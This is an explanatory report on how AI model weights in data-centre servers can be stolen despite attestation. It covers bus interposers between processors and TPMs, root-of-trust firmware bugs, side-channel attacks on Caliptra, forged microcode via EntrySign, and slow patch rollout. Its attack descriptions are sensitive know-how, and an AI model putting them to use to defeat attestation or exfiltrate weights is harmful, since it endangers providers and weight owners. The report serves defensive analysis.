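Someone with access to the hardware can change the wiring between a server's security chips, extract a key from one of them, or replace a part before the server reaches the data centre. In several of these cases every measurement stays correct, so a server that has been tampered with can still pass attestation.

### A device on the flash wires

The protection Titan and Cerberus offer against tampering with the flash wires depends on which side of the security chip the attacker works on. If an attacker replaces the flash chip, Titan reads the new contents and rejects them. Google lists swapping flash chips, in data centres and in the supply chain, among the attacks Titan should stop.

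An interposer between Titan and the processor can bypass this check by letting Titan approve the genuine firmware and then giving the processor different firmware. In the toy example, Titan would sign a report with the approved measurement, 41, while the processor ran firmware with the measurement 86. The signature would be genuine, and the report would accurately describe the bytes Titan had read.

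Designers of hardware roots of trust (RoTs) acknowledge that physical attackers can bypass one on a separate chip. Google writes that attackers can get past an external RoT "by tampering with the relatively low-speed SPI bus". CHIPS Alliance writes in the Caliptra specification, "Physical adversaries with reasonable skill can bypass a discrete RoT's detection capabilities". Both are arguing for an RoT inside the processor's package, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of chips on the board. But Google's statement also counts against Titan, its own product.

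### A device between the processor and the TPM

Servers that keep boot measurements in a separate TPM have a similar weakness. The processor sends each measurement to the TPM as a command, usually over another SPI connection, and the TPM doesn't normally check who sent it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read these commands, drop or alter them, add new ones, or remove the TPM and use it elsewhere.

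Suppose the firmware measures 41 and the attacker's operating system measures 86, so the register should end at 15. A device on the wires drops the 86 and sends the approved value, 27, so the register ends at 53 instead. The TPM then signs a genuine report of 53. The verifier's fresh random number doesn't reveal the substitution, because the TPM is in fact answering at that moment. The TPM will also decrypt any secret sealed to 53, and may send it back over the wires the attacker is watching.

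This attack may not require a visit to the data centre. On some boards a small programmable chip already sits between the processor and the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an intruder who takes over such a chip remotely could use it as the interposer.

### The 2026 remedy and its gaps

The Trusted Computing Group's guidance would protect the connection with an encrypted session. It is a release candidate dated 28 May 2026, published for public review, with a warning not to design products from it yet. It requires a root of trust inside the processor's package, which could be Caliptra, and works as follows:

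1. The on-chip root of trust measures the boot firmware and derives a key from the measurement.
2. The boot firmware reads the TPM's public identity key and records it in the on-chip root of trust. This changes the processor's key and puts the TPM's identity in the processor's certificate.
3. The firmware uses the processor's key to open an encrypted SPDM session with the TPM.
4. Measurements and secrets travel inside the session. The TPM can bind a secret to the processor's key, so only the same processor running the same boot firmware can use it.
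5. If a message goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware closes the session and has the on-chip root of trust disable the key until the next restart.

Earlier schemes gave the boot firmware a fixed secret to identify itself to the TPM. An attacker who controls the flash wires can replace the firmware and use the original's secret. In the new scheme, different firmware gets a different key.

An attacker might add a second TPM, send the true measurements to it, and give false ones to the genuine TPM. The processor's certificate exposes this because it identifies the TPM that received the measurements. To stop an attacker from swapping the TPMs later in the boot, each stage passes the TPM's identity to the next stage, which checks that the identity hasn't changed.

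An attacker can also reset the TPM while the processor keeps running, which clears the registers so that they can be filled with false measurements. Early firmware therefore stores a marker in the TPM that a reset erases, then gives up access to the key needed to create another. A verifier can detect that something went wrong by checking whether the marker is missing.

The Trusted Computing Group prefers sending firmware measurements straight to the on-chip root of trust, which avoids exposed wires. It also advises verifiers not to rely on ordinary TPM registers for the integrity of the processor's firmware. For systems without SPDM, it offers a session similar to SPDM's that uses the TPM's own encryption, but only as a stopgap.

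The guidance leaves out several attacks that matter to a weight owner:

- someone tapping the connection between two processors in the same server
- a device that reads the server's memory directly, or a thief who chills a memory module and removes it
- theft of the secrets from which the TPM or the processor derives its keys
- opening the package of either chip

The DGX B200 has two host processors, so the gap between processors applies to a typical AI server. The guidance also covers only the wires to the TPM, so an attacker could tap the connection between a processor and a GPU without disturbing any of the five steps.

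### The checking chip as a target

A chip that checks flash must first read whatever is there, including any data an attacker wrote. NCC Group's *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (2023) gives an example from Tektagon OpenEdition, root-of-trust firmware that AMI contributed to the Open Compute Project in October 2022. The reviewer found two flaws in the firmware in one afternoon.

One flaw was in the code that reads a public key from flash. The code took the key's length from the flash and copied that much data into a 512-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. An attacker who altered the flash could therefore have corrupted the chip's memory and taken over the chip, which was meant to detect such alterations. The firmware also lacked a common defence that makes memory errors harder to exploit.

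The other flaw was in the code that handles commands from the BMC and the main board. A long enough series of commands could write up to 192 bytes past the end of a 64-byte buffer. An attacker could send those commands from a device attached to the wires, but NCC Group considered a compromised BMC a more likely source.

By April 2023 AMI had fixed the command flaw and part of the flash flaw, and NCC Group later confirmed that nothing used the remaining faulty functions. The review shows that adding a protection chip also adds code attackers can target, and that publishing the code helped someone find the bugs quickly. It doesn't show that Titan, Cerberus or Nitro has similar bugs.

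### Glitches, power measurements and opened packages

A root of trust inside the processor avoids the exposed flash wires, but an attacker can still attack the processor itself. In fault injection, or glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings to cause an error, such as a skipped signature check. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret from measurements such as the chip's power use or timing. An invasive attack involves opening the chip's package to probe or photograph the circuits.

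Caliptra's threat model includes glitching and side-channel attacks but excludes any attack that requires removing the package lid. Within that limit, CHIPS Alliance considers even attackers who pour liquid nitrogen over the chip, heat it above 100°C or listen to the sounds it makes. But the threat model lists countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis only as a "strong recommendation".

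CHIPS Alliance worries most about attackers in the supply chain, who have almost unlimited time. If they can glitch a chip into revealing its secret without damaging the chip, they can send it on to the customer and impersonate it later. In its specification, CHIPS Alliance therefore asks chip makers to shield the fuses that hold the secret well enough that reading them destroys the chip. The attacker would then have to slip a counterfeit into the shipment, which is harder to do unnoticed.

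Side-channel attacks get a lower priority because Caliptra should occupy less than one square millimetre of a much larger chip, and activity in the rest of the chip makes its signals hard to pick out. This masking is plausible for an accelerator with billions of busy transistors, though the surrounding circuits may be much quieter early in boot.

### Published tests of Caliptra and OpenTitan

The most detailed tests are of Adams Bridge, the circuit that makes Caliptra's post-quantum signatures. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh loaded an early version onto an FPGA, a chip that can be configured to act as different circuits, and recorded its power use during 10,000 signing operations.

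The secret key consists of many numbers, each with about 8.4 million possible values. For each possible value of one number, the researchers predicted how many bits would flip in a particular register and compared the predictions with the recordings. The correct value gave the best match. They recovered part of the key with a reported success rate of 99.99% and explained how an attacker with the relevant part of the key could compute the rest and forge certificates.

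Caliptra clears the circuit's registers after each operation so that no secrets remain, but this made the attack easier because the researchers knew the starting value of every bit. The version they tested had no protection against side channels, and its documentation didn't claim any.

The designers of Adam's Bridge have since added side-channel protection. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, describes how the design combines masking and shuffling. (This is Emre Karabulut of Microsoft, not Merve Karabulut, who worked on the attack.) Masking splits a secret number into random parts, so that measuring one part reveals nothing. Shuffling varies the order of the calculations. The masked design takes six times the area and makes signing 37% slower.

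The designers tested the circuit on an FPGA by comparing recordings made with a fixed input to recordings made with random inputs. If the two groups differ by more than 4.5 on a standard statistical test, the circuit may be leaking information. The scores stayed below this threshold after a million recordings.

Saarinen (2025) got a very different result in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*. Saarinen simulated the first release of Adams Bridge and counted the bits that changed in each clock cycle. With 11,000 simulated recordings, one score reached 185.5. The largest leaks came at the start of signing, when the circuit unpacks the secret key without masking it.

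The results differ partly because the tests covered different things. The designers' graphs cover the masked multiplication and the step after it, whereas Saarinen examined the whole operation. A simulation also lacks the noise of a real measurement. But Saarinen found smaller leaks in the masked parts too, and suspected bugs there. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), both outside analyses used the first release, while Caliptra 2.1 contains a later one.

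A leak does not necessarily reveal the key. Saarinen notes that Adams Bridge moves many bits at once, so an attacker may learn very little about each one.

Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, also report leakage in simulation. They found that the shuffling chooses among only 64 orders at each layer of the calculation. Their work deserves less weight because its third version reverses or withdraws many earlier results. The failed leakage test included some unmasked circuitry, so it doesn't prove that the masking failed. The researchers also recovered no key from hardware.

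The circuitry and time this protection requires will affect how much of it reaches products. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes replacing one masked step with a version that uses 86.7% fewer of an FPGA's basic logic units and runs 12 times as fast.

There is less published evidence on fault injection. Saarinen described a possible attack in which a glitch makes Caliptra accept forged firmware. For certain malformed signatures, Adams Bridge returned a predictable value that a forger could match. A fix in Caliptra's firmware already checked for this case, but Saarinen noted that the check looked unprotected against a glitch. The relevant firmware was unfinished, so Saarinen couldn't demonstrate the attack.

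OpenTitan's firmware includes protections against glitches. Software normally stores true and false as 1 and 0, which differ by one bit. OpenTitan uses two longer values that differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. It also repeats important comparisons, so skipping one instruction is not enough to bypass a check. *SYNFI* (2022) analysed OpenTitan's design for vulnerability to faults before manufacture, partly because attackers can read an open design too.

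Such precautions are easy to miss in a large body of code. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit parts of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, a category that includes missing protection against glitches. A bug found in several runs can count more than once. All three projects require defences against physical attacks, but MacDonald and colleagues examined only code and circuit descriptions and didn't try to glitch a chip.

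None of these tests involved a finished accelerator in a working server. They suggest that a technician with ten minutes beside a rack would have trouble extracting a Caliptra key, but they provide much less evidence about a well-equipped attacker who has the chip for a month.

### From the factory to the data centre

An attacker who steals an accelerator's device secret during manufacture can impersonate the accelerator from another machine. The accelerator arrives unaltered, so nobody can detect the theft from its measurements. If a key service sends the impostor the key to the model weights, the attacker can decrypt them.

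Owner-programmed entropy protects against this, as long as the provider uses it and registers the new key safely.

Swapped parts are easier to catch because a different chip normally has a different identity. Microsoft tracks these identities for Azure in Project Odyssey. Suppliers upload a signed list of the roots of trust they have made, such as Cerberus chips and TPMs. Microsoft can then check the identities as workers assemble the chips into components, server blades and racks, and again when the racks reach the data centre. Attestation can also check a server's identity before it joins the fleet, and Microsoft expects servers to repeat attestation periodically.

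The lists are in a database backed by Azure confidential ledger, an append-only record that provides cryptographic evidence of any later change. That evidence matters because an attacker who replaced a motherboard might also try to add the new board's identity to the database. Microsoft says the ledger reduces the risk of tampering even by highly privileged Azure operators.

Project Odyssey should detect an unauthorised motherboard or blade. It can't verify that a supplier submitted an honest list, since the ledger only preserves the submission. It also identifies roots of trust rather than everything attached to them, so a genuine motherboard would still have the right identity if someone soldered an extra chip to it in transit. Microsoft's account of the project doesn't mention GPUs.

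### Added circuits and probes

A probe that only reads signals from a wire changes no code or settings, so the server's measurements stay the same. An added circuit with its own power and memory can also leave them unchanged. A malicious PCIe card is somewhat easier to notice if it responds when the server scans for attached devices, but a passive tap doesn't need to respond.

What a probe can learn depends on where it is and whether the data there is encrypted.

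| Location | What passes there | What limits a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory modules | Decrypted weights, in systems where the host handles them | Memory encryption, if the provider has turned it on |
| PCIe connection to a GPU | Weights on their way to the GPU | An encrypted session with the GPU, or encryption of the PCIe link |
| Links between GPUs | Intermediate results, and sometimes weights | Link encryption, if the GPUs support it |
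| Network cables | Weights files and other traffic | Network encryption |
| GPU memory | Decrypted weights while the model runs | On current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the memory is inside the GPU's package |

Fast connections are harder to tap than an SPI wire, but tapping them is still possible. The October 2025 article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reported that researchers used inexpensive devices on the memory connection to break confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors, and in one case extracted attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a valid-looking attestation report for a machine that never booted the approved software.

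### Physical controls

Providers therefore rely on building security, staff procedures and board design for much of their protection against tampering. AWS, for example, uses two-factor checks and visitor escorts. Google uses metal detectors that can detect someone carrying out a drive, and also encrypts the drives so that security doesn't depend on detecting theft.

Google also designs its servers to offer fewer opportunities for tampering. Its custom motherboards have only the connectors they need, and the design can omit debug ports and include signals that show when somebody plugs in or removes a connector. Firmware settings restrict what a rogue PCIe device can read from memory. In September 2024, Google said it was adding encryption of PCIe traffic to defend against more sophisticated interposers.

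These controls don't cover every machine equally. Google can redesign its own boards, but it also uses ready-made machines from other companies and routes their management traffic through its own processors. It encrypts the memory of confidential computing machines, and of other machines in its "lower assurance edge data centers". This wording suggests that some ordinary servers in its main data centres rely on the building's physical security to protect their memory. Google encrypts network traffic passing through its switches, but says only that "some" machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary protection.

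Guards and locked doors also work less well against repair staff and contractors, who, as Google acknowledges, have a legitimate reason to handle the hardware. Attestation after a repair would detect changed firmware, and an inventory would reveal an unrecorded part, but someone would have to inspect the machine to find a probe.

NCC Group observes that cloud operators often discount physical attacks because their data centres are secure. It advises them to consider hardware implants and malicious or coerced insiders, especially when the servers are in another company's building. An AI developer that rents capacity from a cloud provider that leases space from a data-centre operator depends on both companies' staff and on everyone who handled the server before it arrived.

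## Flawed signed firmware and compromise after boot

An attacker can steal the weights from a server that passes every check and has no added circuits or swapped parts. A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but those people may have missed a bug that lets an attacker take over the machine. In the toy example, the approved firmware measures 41 and the register ends at 53. Both values are the same if the firmware has such a bug, so the key service still releases the weights key.

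### Flaws in approved components, 2025 and 2026

Researchers and vendors disclosed many such flaws in 2025 and 2026. The table lists five, with what is publicly known about the hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers.

| Component | What an attacker could do | Fix | Hyperscaler servers exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC software for BMCs | Take control over a network without logging in | AMI patch in March 2025, then one from each server maker | Not publicly known |
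| Supermicro BMC firmware | Install firmware that Supermicro never signed | Third attempt, January 2026 | Not publicly known |
| AMD Zen processors | Load forged microcode | New boot firmware from December 2024 | Yes at Google, which patched before disclosure |
| TPMs that use the standard's reference code | Get a fake key certified and forge attestations | Vendors' updates, August 2026 | Apparently at Google; no statement from AWS or Microsoft in the public listing |
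| Management controller on NVIDIA GPU boards | Go from controlling the BMC to controlling this controller | Version 1.6.0 for the Hopper generation | Not publicly known |

MegaRAC gives special treatment to requests from the server's own processors, but it identified those requests by headers that the sender writes. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker could forge these headers and become an administrator without a password. The attacker could then rewrite firmware, destroy hardware with excess voltage, or move on to other BMCs. Rewriting firmware would change a measurement, but using only the BMC's normal powers would not.

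AMI had patched a similar flaw in 2023. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, that patch worked, but a new way to bypass the login later appeared.

The Hacker News (2025) lists affected servers from HPE, Asus and ASRockRack, none of them a hyperscaler's own design. AWS and Google also have some protection against this kind of flaw. On a Nitro server, the Controller is the only gateway to AWS's management systems. Google says it routes the management traffic of other companies' machines through its own processors, so it doesn't depend on their designs for authentication, the step that failed here. Smaller clouds that rent out standard servers have more reason to worry.

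The Supermicro flaws were in the code that checks signatures. A Supermicro firmware image contains a table of its parts and their locations. The BMC hashes the parts that the table marks as signed and compares the result with the signature, but an attacker could supply a different table. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), from the security company Binarly, describes how its researchers moved the genuine parts to an unused area of the image, pointed a new table at them, and put their own code in the original location. The BMC checked the genuine parts and then booted the researchers' code.

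Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this:

1. In January 2025 it restricted where the listed parts could be. Binarly moved the genuine parts to a permitted location.
2. The next fix required the table to be in its proper place and to include an entry covering that place. Binarly added an entry one byte long.
3. In January 2026 Supermicro made sure that an attacker can't change the table without changing the hash that the signature covers. Binarly confirmed that this blocks the trick. But on one of the two motherboards it examined, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system could potentially bypass them.

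The attack needs administrator access to the BMC. On one motherboard, the researchers' code ran even with the BMC's root-of-trust feature on. Ivanov (2025) had reported the same result for an earlier flaw. A separate chip that hashes the entire flash should still detect the change, unless it relies on the same table.

### Forged microcode and forged attestations

The AMD flaw, called EntrySign, affects microcode, which a processor should accept only if AMD has signed it. To check a signature, the processor first reduces the data to a short value, for which AMD used a function called AES-CMAC. AES-CMAC is secure while its key is secret, but anyone who knows the key can find a second input that gives the same value, much as 86 brought the toy register back to 53. According to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from public NIST documentation since its first Zen processors.

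Google's researchers found the flaw and demonstrated it on an AMD server processor, using microcode that made the random-number instruction always return 4. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory and notes that the demonstration also marked each 4 as invalid, so correctly written programs would reject it. A real attacker would leave out this marking so that programs would accept the value.

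An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, so the most likely attackers are insiders or intruders who have already escaped from a virtual machine. But confidential virtual machines are supposed to keep these people out. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) adds that malicious microcode could also corrupt how an ordinary server executes instructions.

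The flaw affected Google's confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say that Google had fixed its servers by the day of disclosure and had found no evidence of attacks. Customers can check that the fix is in place because AMD's attestation report includes version numbers. Google lists minimum versions of 24 for the security firmware and 219 for the microcode. In hexadecimal, 219 is DB, which matches the end of the fixed version number in AMD's bulletin for its Milan processors.

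Later flaws affected the same kind of evidence. In May 2026 Google Cloud reported a bug that could let a malicious hypervisor run its own code on AMD's secure processor, which attests to these virtual machines. In August it reported flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could let someone controlling the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory. Google had already upgraded its servers to protect against them. An owner who relies on Intel or AMD instead of the cloud provider is exposed to that company's bugs.

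VRT10, the TPM flaw in the table, lets an attacker get a false certificate for an outside key. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains how. A TPM keeps loaded keys in slots. The attacker loads an outside key, removes it, and starts a hash calculation in the same slot. The TPM hasn't erased the removed key's name, so it uses that name when the attacker requests a certificate.

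A certificate authority can defend itself before anyone patches the TPMs. A TPM's statement about a key contains two names that match only if the key came from outside the TPM, so the authority can refuse any statement in which they match. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), the first vendors heard about the flaw 113 days before it became public. AMD and Intel confirmed they were affected. Google had given the center no statement, but it promised in its own bulletin to update customers' systems during planned maintenance.

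### Accelerator boards

NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry the GPUs in many AI servers, have a management controller separate from the server's BMC. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that a BMC administrator could also gain administrator access to this controller on eight-GPU Hopper systems. The same alert covers a flaw in the GPU's boot firmware that a tenant could use to disrupt service. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a similar management-controller flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

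An attacker could combine this kind of flaw with a login bypass like the one in MegaRAC to take over the BMC and then the GPU board's controller. The published descriptions list information disclosure among the possible effects but don't show that an attacker could read weights from GPU memory.

More flaws probably remain undiscovered. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* listed a low-severity flaw in a B300 microcontroller that could let debug modes override locks.

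### Leaked and misused signing keys

An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign malicious firmware and install it on any machine that accepts the key, without needing a bug in the existing firmware. EntrySign had much the same effect for microcode, although nobody stole AMD's private key.

Measured boot can still catch the malicious firmware if the verifier checks hashes. Suppose the attacker's firmware has a hash of 86. Verified boot accepts its signature, but the register reads 91 instead of the expected 53, so the machine fails attestation. If the policy accepts any code from an approved signer, the machine passes. Signer-based policies are easier to maintain, but they let an attacker with a stolen signing key get past both verified boot and attestation.

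A dishonest employee with access to the signing process is harder to stop. If this person signs malicious firmware and adds its hash to the approved list, the machine will pass attestation because its measurements match the list. The operator has to prevent this earlier by requiring other people to review the code and approve its release. Google says its controls on administrative actions require several people, so that no one account can do this kind of damage.

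After a signing key leaks, the vendor has to revoke it, sign the current firmware with a new one, and get every machine to accept the change. The order of steps matters because machines that trust only the old key will reject the new firmware. Ivanov found that Supermicro's fixed firmware still used the old signing key. There was no evidence that the key had leaked, but the vulnerable versions still had valid signatures. The new checks blocked those versions only because the versions stored some parts in locations that Supermicro no longer allows. Binarly recommended changing the key as well.

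### From disclosure to the last patched machine

EntrySign shows how long it can take for a fix to spread.

| Date | Event | Days since Google's report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives its customers a fix under embargo | 83 |
| 21 January 2025 | A researcher notices that Asus has revealed the fix early | 118 |
| 3 February 2025 | Google and AMD disclose the flaw; Google Cloud has patched its servers | 131 |
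| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools | 161 |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5 to the affected processors | 194 |
| 3 June 2025 | The server maker MiTAC issues its own notice | 251 |
| 6 April 2026 | Ubuntu is still advising administrators to update | 558 |

Google had an unusual advantage because its own researchers found the flaw. Owners of ordinary servers had to wait for their server maker to release new boot firmware and then restart each machine. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) says AMD had received no reports of attacks, but the tools had been public for three months by then.

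Nobody has published a date by which every machine will be patched, and some may never get the fix. Machines without it also miss later fixes. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a machine with the old boot firmware can't load newer microcode and is limited to the last compatible release, from October 2025.

Attackers exploited the MegaRAC flaw. AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies. An agency that waited until the deadline would have run vulnerable BMCs for 127 days after AMI released the patch.

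A provider can fix its own servers faster, but not instantly. Suppose it has 1,000 AI servers and spends two weeks testing a fix. Updating the motherboard firmware of a DGX B200 takes about 85 minutes. If the provider takes 20 servers out of service at a time, it needs 50 rounds, or about 71 hours, and finishes on day 17.

The provider also has to stop accepting the old version, or an attacker could reinstall it on a patched server and use the old flaw. If the provider revokes the old version on day 0, all 1,000 servers fail attestation and the model goes offline. If it waits until day 17, an attacker has three more days to roll back servers patched on day 14. Google's policies and credentials are specific to each machine, so Google could revoke a server's old ones as soon as it patched that server. Minimum version numbers then keep the old firmware from running, and version-bound keys keep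 it from reading new secrets.

Weight owners could ask for their servers to be patched first. If the model runs on 100 of the 1,000 servers, the provider could patch those in five rounds, or about seven hours, and the owner's key service could require the new version from then on. The two weeks of testing would still come first. The provider might shorten the testing for a severe flaw, at the risk of releasing an update that breaks the servers.

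### When running code differs from booted code

Attestation normally describes how a machine started, but a server may then run for weeks and be compromised during that time. Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel's virtualisation code, became public in July 2026. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that someone with full control of one virtual machine could take over the host and every other virtual machine on it, if the host allowed virtual machines to run their own virtual machines. A host with this flaw could boot a correctly signed kernel, attest to it, and lose control to a tenant an hour later.

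Google fixed Januscape by patching its hypervisors while they ran, so customers' virtual machines didn't have to restart. *The Tale of Google's Response to Reptar CPU Vulnerability* (Hussin, 2023) describes a similar fix in 2023 for Reptar, an Intel processor flaw that Google had found. New boot firmware would have disrupted service, so Google loaded corrected microcode into running servers across its fleet.

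AWS can replace the entire Nitro hypervisor in place while customers' instances keep running. It also uses signed packages to update the control firmware on running Nitro Cards. These methods shorten the patching period from weeks to perhaps hours, but the code in memory is then no longer the code that the machine measured at boot.

In the toy example, suppose the second measurement, 27, belongs to hypervisor version A, and the fixed version B measures 33.

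| Server | Booted | Running now | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated without a restart | A | B | 4127 → 53 |
| Restarted after the update | B | B | 4133 → 59 |
| Taken over by an intruder | A | A, with the intruder's code added | 4127 → 53 |

A verifier that reads only the register can't distinguish the repaired server from the one the intruder controls. It will reject both servers if it requires 59 and admit both if it accepts 53.

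The provider could add each live update to the register. The repaired server would then extend 53 with 33 and get 5333 → 95. But if the hypervisor recorded the update, an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could also submit 33 and reach 95. So a component that the hypervisor can't control has to record the update. On a Nitro server, the Controller would be the natural choice, since it stores the hypervisor's code and loads it at boot. AWS's description of live updates doesn't mention a new measurement.

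Signature checks keep unapproved code out of live updates, but an intruder who exploits a bug doesn't use the update process. The Nitro hypervisor's design gives some protection because it has no shell, network software or general-purpose file system. AWS also says that the Nitro Cards reject any attempt by the hypervisor to contact them, and that they raise an alarm if it tries. An intruder would therefore have few tools and no direct route to the network.

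Repeating attestation won't find malicious code that exists only in the host's memory. A TPM signs a fresh random number each time, but its boot measurements are the same as before. A repeated check can reveal a restart into different software, or altered firmware on a device that measures itself again on request. It also lets the verifier apply a new policy, so a server running a version that was acceptable last week can fail today.

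A restart clears that code and measures the firmware again. If a provider restarts its servers every 30 days, an intruder who arrives at a random time has 15 days on average before the next restart, and weekly restarts reduce this to three and a half. But copying a 700 GB model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes. Restarts help against an intruder who wants to stay, for instance to spy on users' prompts, but they do little against one who has already found a way to send the weights out. An intruder can also return after the restart if the bug is still there.

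### Theft through authorised access

The software that answers users' requests needs access to the decrypted weights, or to the accelerators that hold them. An attacker who exploits a bug in that software with a malformed request gets the same access. The hardware allows this because an approved program is reading memory that it has permission to read. Attestation only controls which program receives the key, so it doesn't prevent that program from being misused afterwards. Giving the weights to a smaller program that does little else would reduce the number of bugs that could expose them, and limits on outgoing data could slow the theft.

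An authorised insider may not need to exploit any flaw. An engineer with permission to export a model for testing could copy it to a personal account, even if the server running the export has all the expected measurements. Requiring a second person's approval and reviewing the logs both help, but these are controls on people rather than machines.

A thief with that engineer's stolen login could instead download the weights from storage to any computer, whether or not it could pass attestation. Encrypting the weights a second time, with a key that only attested servers can obtain, would leave the thief with an unreadable file, unless the login also let the thief change the key's policy.

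A paying customer can copy a model through its public interface without access to the weights, even when every server is working as intended. The customer sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model to imitate its answers, a process called distillation. The copy is usually imperfect and has different weights, but it may reproduce much of what made the original valuable.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. A million answers of 4,000 characters each come to about 4 GB of text. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out those answers would take about 11 hours, while sending out a 700 GB model would take 81 days. The provider has to look for suspicious patterns in how customers use the model, such as many accounts asking systematic questions, but a researcher running a legitimate test can produce the same patterns.
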